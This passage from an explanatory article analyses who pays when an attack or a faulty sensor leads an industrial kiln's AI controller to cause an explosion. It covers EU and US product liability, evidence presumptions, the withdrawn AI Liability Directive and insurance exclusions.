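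The UK outside Northern Ireland does not have to adopt the directive. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI should count as products there too. According to Legal 500, the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Proving what happened

An oxygen reading altered by an attacker looks much like one from a faulty sensor, and a model that responds badly to it may simply have drifted. To tell whether the cause was an attack, a faulty sensor or drift, investigators need records from the operator, developer and cloud host. They also need any log of logins and setpoints in the controller, which the vendor may be able to read remotely.

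A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one log can matter. Suppose 2 per cent of unexplained episodes like this are attacks. Investigators find that the oxygen reading rose smoothly for three hours while related readings stayed the same, which they would expect in 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of innocent faults. The probability of an attack is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 per cent.

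That would not persuade a court that an attack was more likely than not. Suppose the controller's log also shows a login from an unknown computer just before the reading changed, which would happen in 80 per cent of attacks and 0.5 per cent of innocent faults. If the two clues are otherwise unrelated, the probability of an attack rises to about 98 per cent. The outcome of the case could therefore change if the controller deletes its logs after a week.

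The worker does not always have to prove an attack. A model that cuts the air supply because of one false reading may be defective whether an intruder or a dirty sensor produced the reading. A claim against the vendor for the unpatched flaw does require that proof, because the flaw caused the explosion only if somebody exploited it.

The directive makes this easier to prove. If the worker presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor and developer to disclose relevant evidence and may require them to compile it in an understandable form. If either refuses, the court must presume that the refusing party's product was defective.

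Courts must also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. By May 2028 the Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to fix known vulnerabilities without delay, so four months without a patch could trigger this presumption. The court would first have to accept that the rule is meant to prevent physical injury as well as protect data.

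Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes the defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The worker then has to show only that the defect or effect is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the worker need not explain how the AI works. The defendants can still rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with a test in which the same false reading does not slow the fan.

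The directive leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law. In this case, those companies may include the operator and the cloud host. Germany's new law fills most of this gap. According to A&O Shearman, German courts can order suppliers and software or service providers to disclose evidence even if nobody is suing them. But these companies may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption against the defendant. If a party to the lawsuit holds the secrets, the court can have an independent expert examine source code or training data, which the other side sees only through its lawyers.

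The other gap is that a developer can disclose only the evidence it has, so a company that records little may seem safer than one that records everything. The recitals address this with a presumption that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the kiln's AI is probably not high-risk, in which case the AI Act's logging requirements do not apply to it and the court would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty instead.

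### The plant's own losses

Only people can claim under the European Union's directive, so the kiln's operator, a company, cannot use it to recover any of its €4m. Article 6 also excludes property used only for professional purposes, corrupted business data and the defective product itself. The neighbour can still claim €10,000 for the windows.

This exclusion is defensible because the operator, unlike the neighbour, can negotiate terms with its suppliers and repair its own gas detector. But it leaves the largest losses in the accident outside a law intended to modernise liability for AI.

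The operator has to start with its contracts, and the supplier's liability cap may leave the operator bearing most of the loss. It can also claim that the vendor was negligent in not fixing the flaw. In Germany, negligence law protects business property, and the courts generally make a manufacturer disprove fault once the claimant has proved that a defective product caused the damage. The operator could then claim for the filter and for the production it lost as a result, unless its contract with the vendor also limits negligence claims.

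The operator's own negligence would reduce its claim. If a court put 40 per cent of the blame on the operator for leaving its detector broken, the operator could recover at most €2.4m of the €4m, before any cap is applied.

### The law that would have helped the operator

The EU once planned to make such negligence claims easier for businesses as well as individuals. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

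The presumption would have linked a defendant's fault to what the AI did. Suppose the kiln's operator had shown that the developer carelessly failed to test the model, and that the slow fan caused the explosion. The court could then have presumed that the lack of testing led the model to slow the fan. For AI that is not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. The disclosure power would not have covered the kiln's AI, so the proposal would have helped the operator only in part.

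The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the decision official on 6 October 2025.

*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law still governs liability that EU rules do not cover. The kiln's operator may therefore have a good negligence claim in one country and a weak one in another.

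### The same accident in the United States

In nearly every US state, workers' compensation would pay an injured worker's medical costs and part of their lost wages, regardless of who was at fault. In exchange, the worker generally cannot sue the employer. The worker can still sue the vendor and the developer, and the insurer that paid the compensation can usually recover what it paid from any award.

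The controller is a physical product, so the worker could bring an ordinary product liability claim against the vendor. It is less certain whether a cloud-hosted AI counts as a product. Lanphear (2025), a lawyer at Reed Smith, writes that most US jurisdictions do not treat electronic data as a product for strict liability.

The best-known recent case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* instead says that the question remained open and that the case settled before the court reached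 the merits.

The distinction between design and ideas would favour the injured kiln worker, because a fan setpoint is not an opinion. But the developer could argue that it sells a service rather than a product. OpenAI made a similar argument in other lawsuits, calling ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. If a court agreed, the worker would probably have to prove negligence.

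A bill in Congress would remove this uncertainty. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm they cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. It would also restrict unconscionable liability waivers, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. As of August 2026, the bill had not advanced past introduction.

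American law also gives the attacker's role more weight. A vendor can argue that an outsider's crime breaks the causal link between the vendor's mistake and the harm. This argument is weak if the crime was foreseeable, as an attack through a known, unpatched flaw probably would be. Some states let a jury assign part of the fault to the attacker or the employer, and the worker may be unable to collect that share of the damages from anyone.

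U.S. law may protect the plant's property better than the EU directive does. Under the economic loss rule, a business generally cannot recover under product liability law when a product damages only itself. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule for maritime cases in *East River S.S. Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) and left such losses to the contract's warranties. Most states have a similar rule. But in *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), the Court confirmed that an owner can recover for damage to "other property", which in that case included equipment the ship's first user had added.

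The operator's claim for the dust filter may therefore depend on what it bought, even though the cause of the explosion and the amount of damage would be the same. If the vendor sold only the controller, the filter is other property. If one company sold the kiln, filter and controller as a complete system, a court may decide that the product damaged only itself.

### What insurance covers

The operator would normally look first to its property policy, which may cover explosions and the resulting lost production. Many property insurers now restrict cover for losses that involve computers. In 2019 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, published two standard clauses for this purpose. The stricter one, LMA 5401, excludes nearly all such losses. The other, LMA 5400, still covers a fire or explosion that results from a computer error or failure, but not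 one connected with a malicious act.

Under the second clause, an explosion is covered if a sensor failed but excluded if an attacker altered the reading. The operator therefore has a reason to tell its insurer that a fault caused the explosion and to tell a court that a flaw in the vendor's product let in an attacker. It cannot honestly maintain both, and an early statement to the insurer may become evidence in the lawsuit. The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so uncertainty about the cause may help the operator's insurance claim while weakening its claim against the vendor.

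A separate cyber policy may not fill the gap. These policies commonly cover the investigation of an attack, data recovery and some lost income, but exclude injuries and physical damage. An operator whose AI can move machinery needs to ask explicitly for physical damage cover, which some specialist insurers offer.

A hostile government's involvement can also affect cover. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. Whether such an exclusion applies depends heavily on its wording. In 2023 an appeals court in New Jersey held that an older war exclusion did not stop the drug maker Merck from claiming on its property policies for losses from the NotPetya malware, which the US government had attributed to Russia.

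Insurance exclusions for AI began to spread in 2025 and 2026. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These affect the insurance money that a vendor or developer would use to pay an injured worker. They define generative AI broadly, as a trained model that can create content or responses. The kiln's model produces two numbers and is not generative AI in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could argue that a setpoint is a "response".

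The American insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for some management and professional liability policies, which applies to nearly any use or development of AI. An AI developer with that clause in its professional policy would have little cover for its main business. The operator should therefore ask to see the exclusions as well as the certificate showing that the developer has €5m of insurance.

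Other insurers sell cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Whether such a policy would pay out after deliberate manipulation depends on its wording. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies against the new EU rules, and to look for gaps both within each policy and between policies.

### Does liability prevent attacks?

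No court appears to have decided who pays for an adversarial attack on industrial AI. The chatbot cases concern the design of consumer products, and the Merck case concerned ordinary malware. Suppliers and insurers therefore can't look to a judgment to learn what a careful developer should have tested or how much a failure costs.

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues that product liability is well placed to adapt to AI and can help reduce harm, but acknowledges that attributing harm to AI is difficult. When attacks are rare, that difficulty greatly weakens the incentive that liability creates to prevent them.

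Suppose attacks of this kind injure someone at one plant in 1,000 each year, and each injury costs €600,000. The vendor's expected liability is €600 per plant if every victim can prove the case, but €150 if only one in four can. Even if the EU's presumptions let three in four succeed, the expected liability would be €450, less than the €1,500 per plant that the controller update cost in the earlier example. Avoiding injury claims would not by itself justify the cost of the update.

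If faulty sensors caused the same injury ten times as often as attacks, and half of those victims could prove their case, these faults would add €3,000 per plant to expected liability. A controller that keeps the fan from slowing below a safe limit protects against both faulty sensors and attackers. Liability can therefore justify the cost of a defence against a rare attack if the same defence also prevents a common accident.

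That reasoning does not apply to searching for backdoors, which protects only against a deliberate act and may find nothing for years. A developer that skips the search saves money immediately, and a victim may never discover the backdoor. Insurers could require the search, but those that exclude AI from cover altogether have no reason to. A regulator or a customer can at least demand the test results before the model is connected to a kiln.
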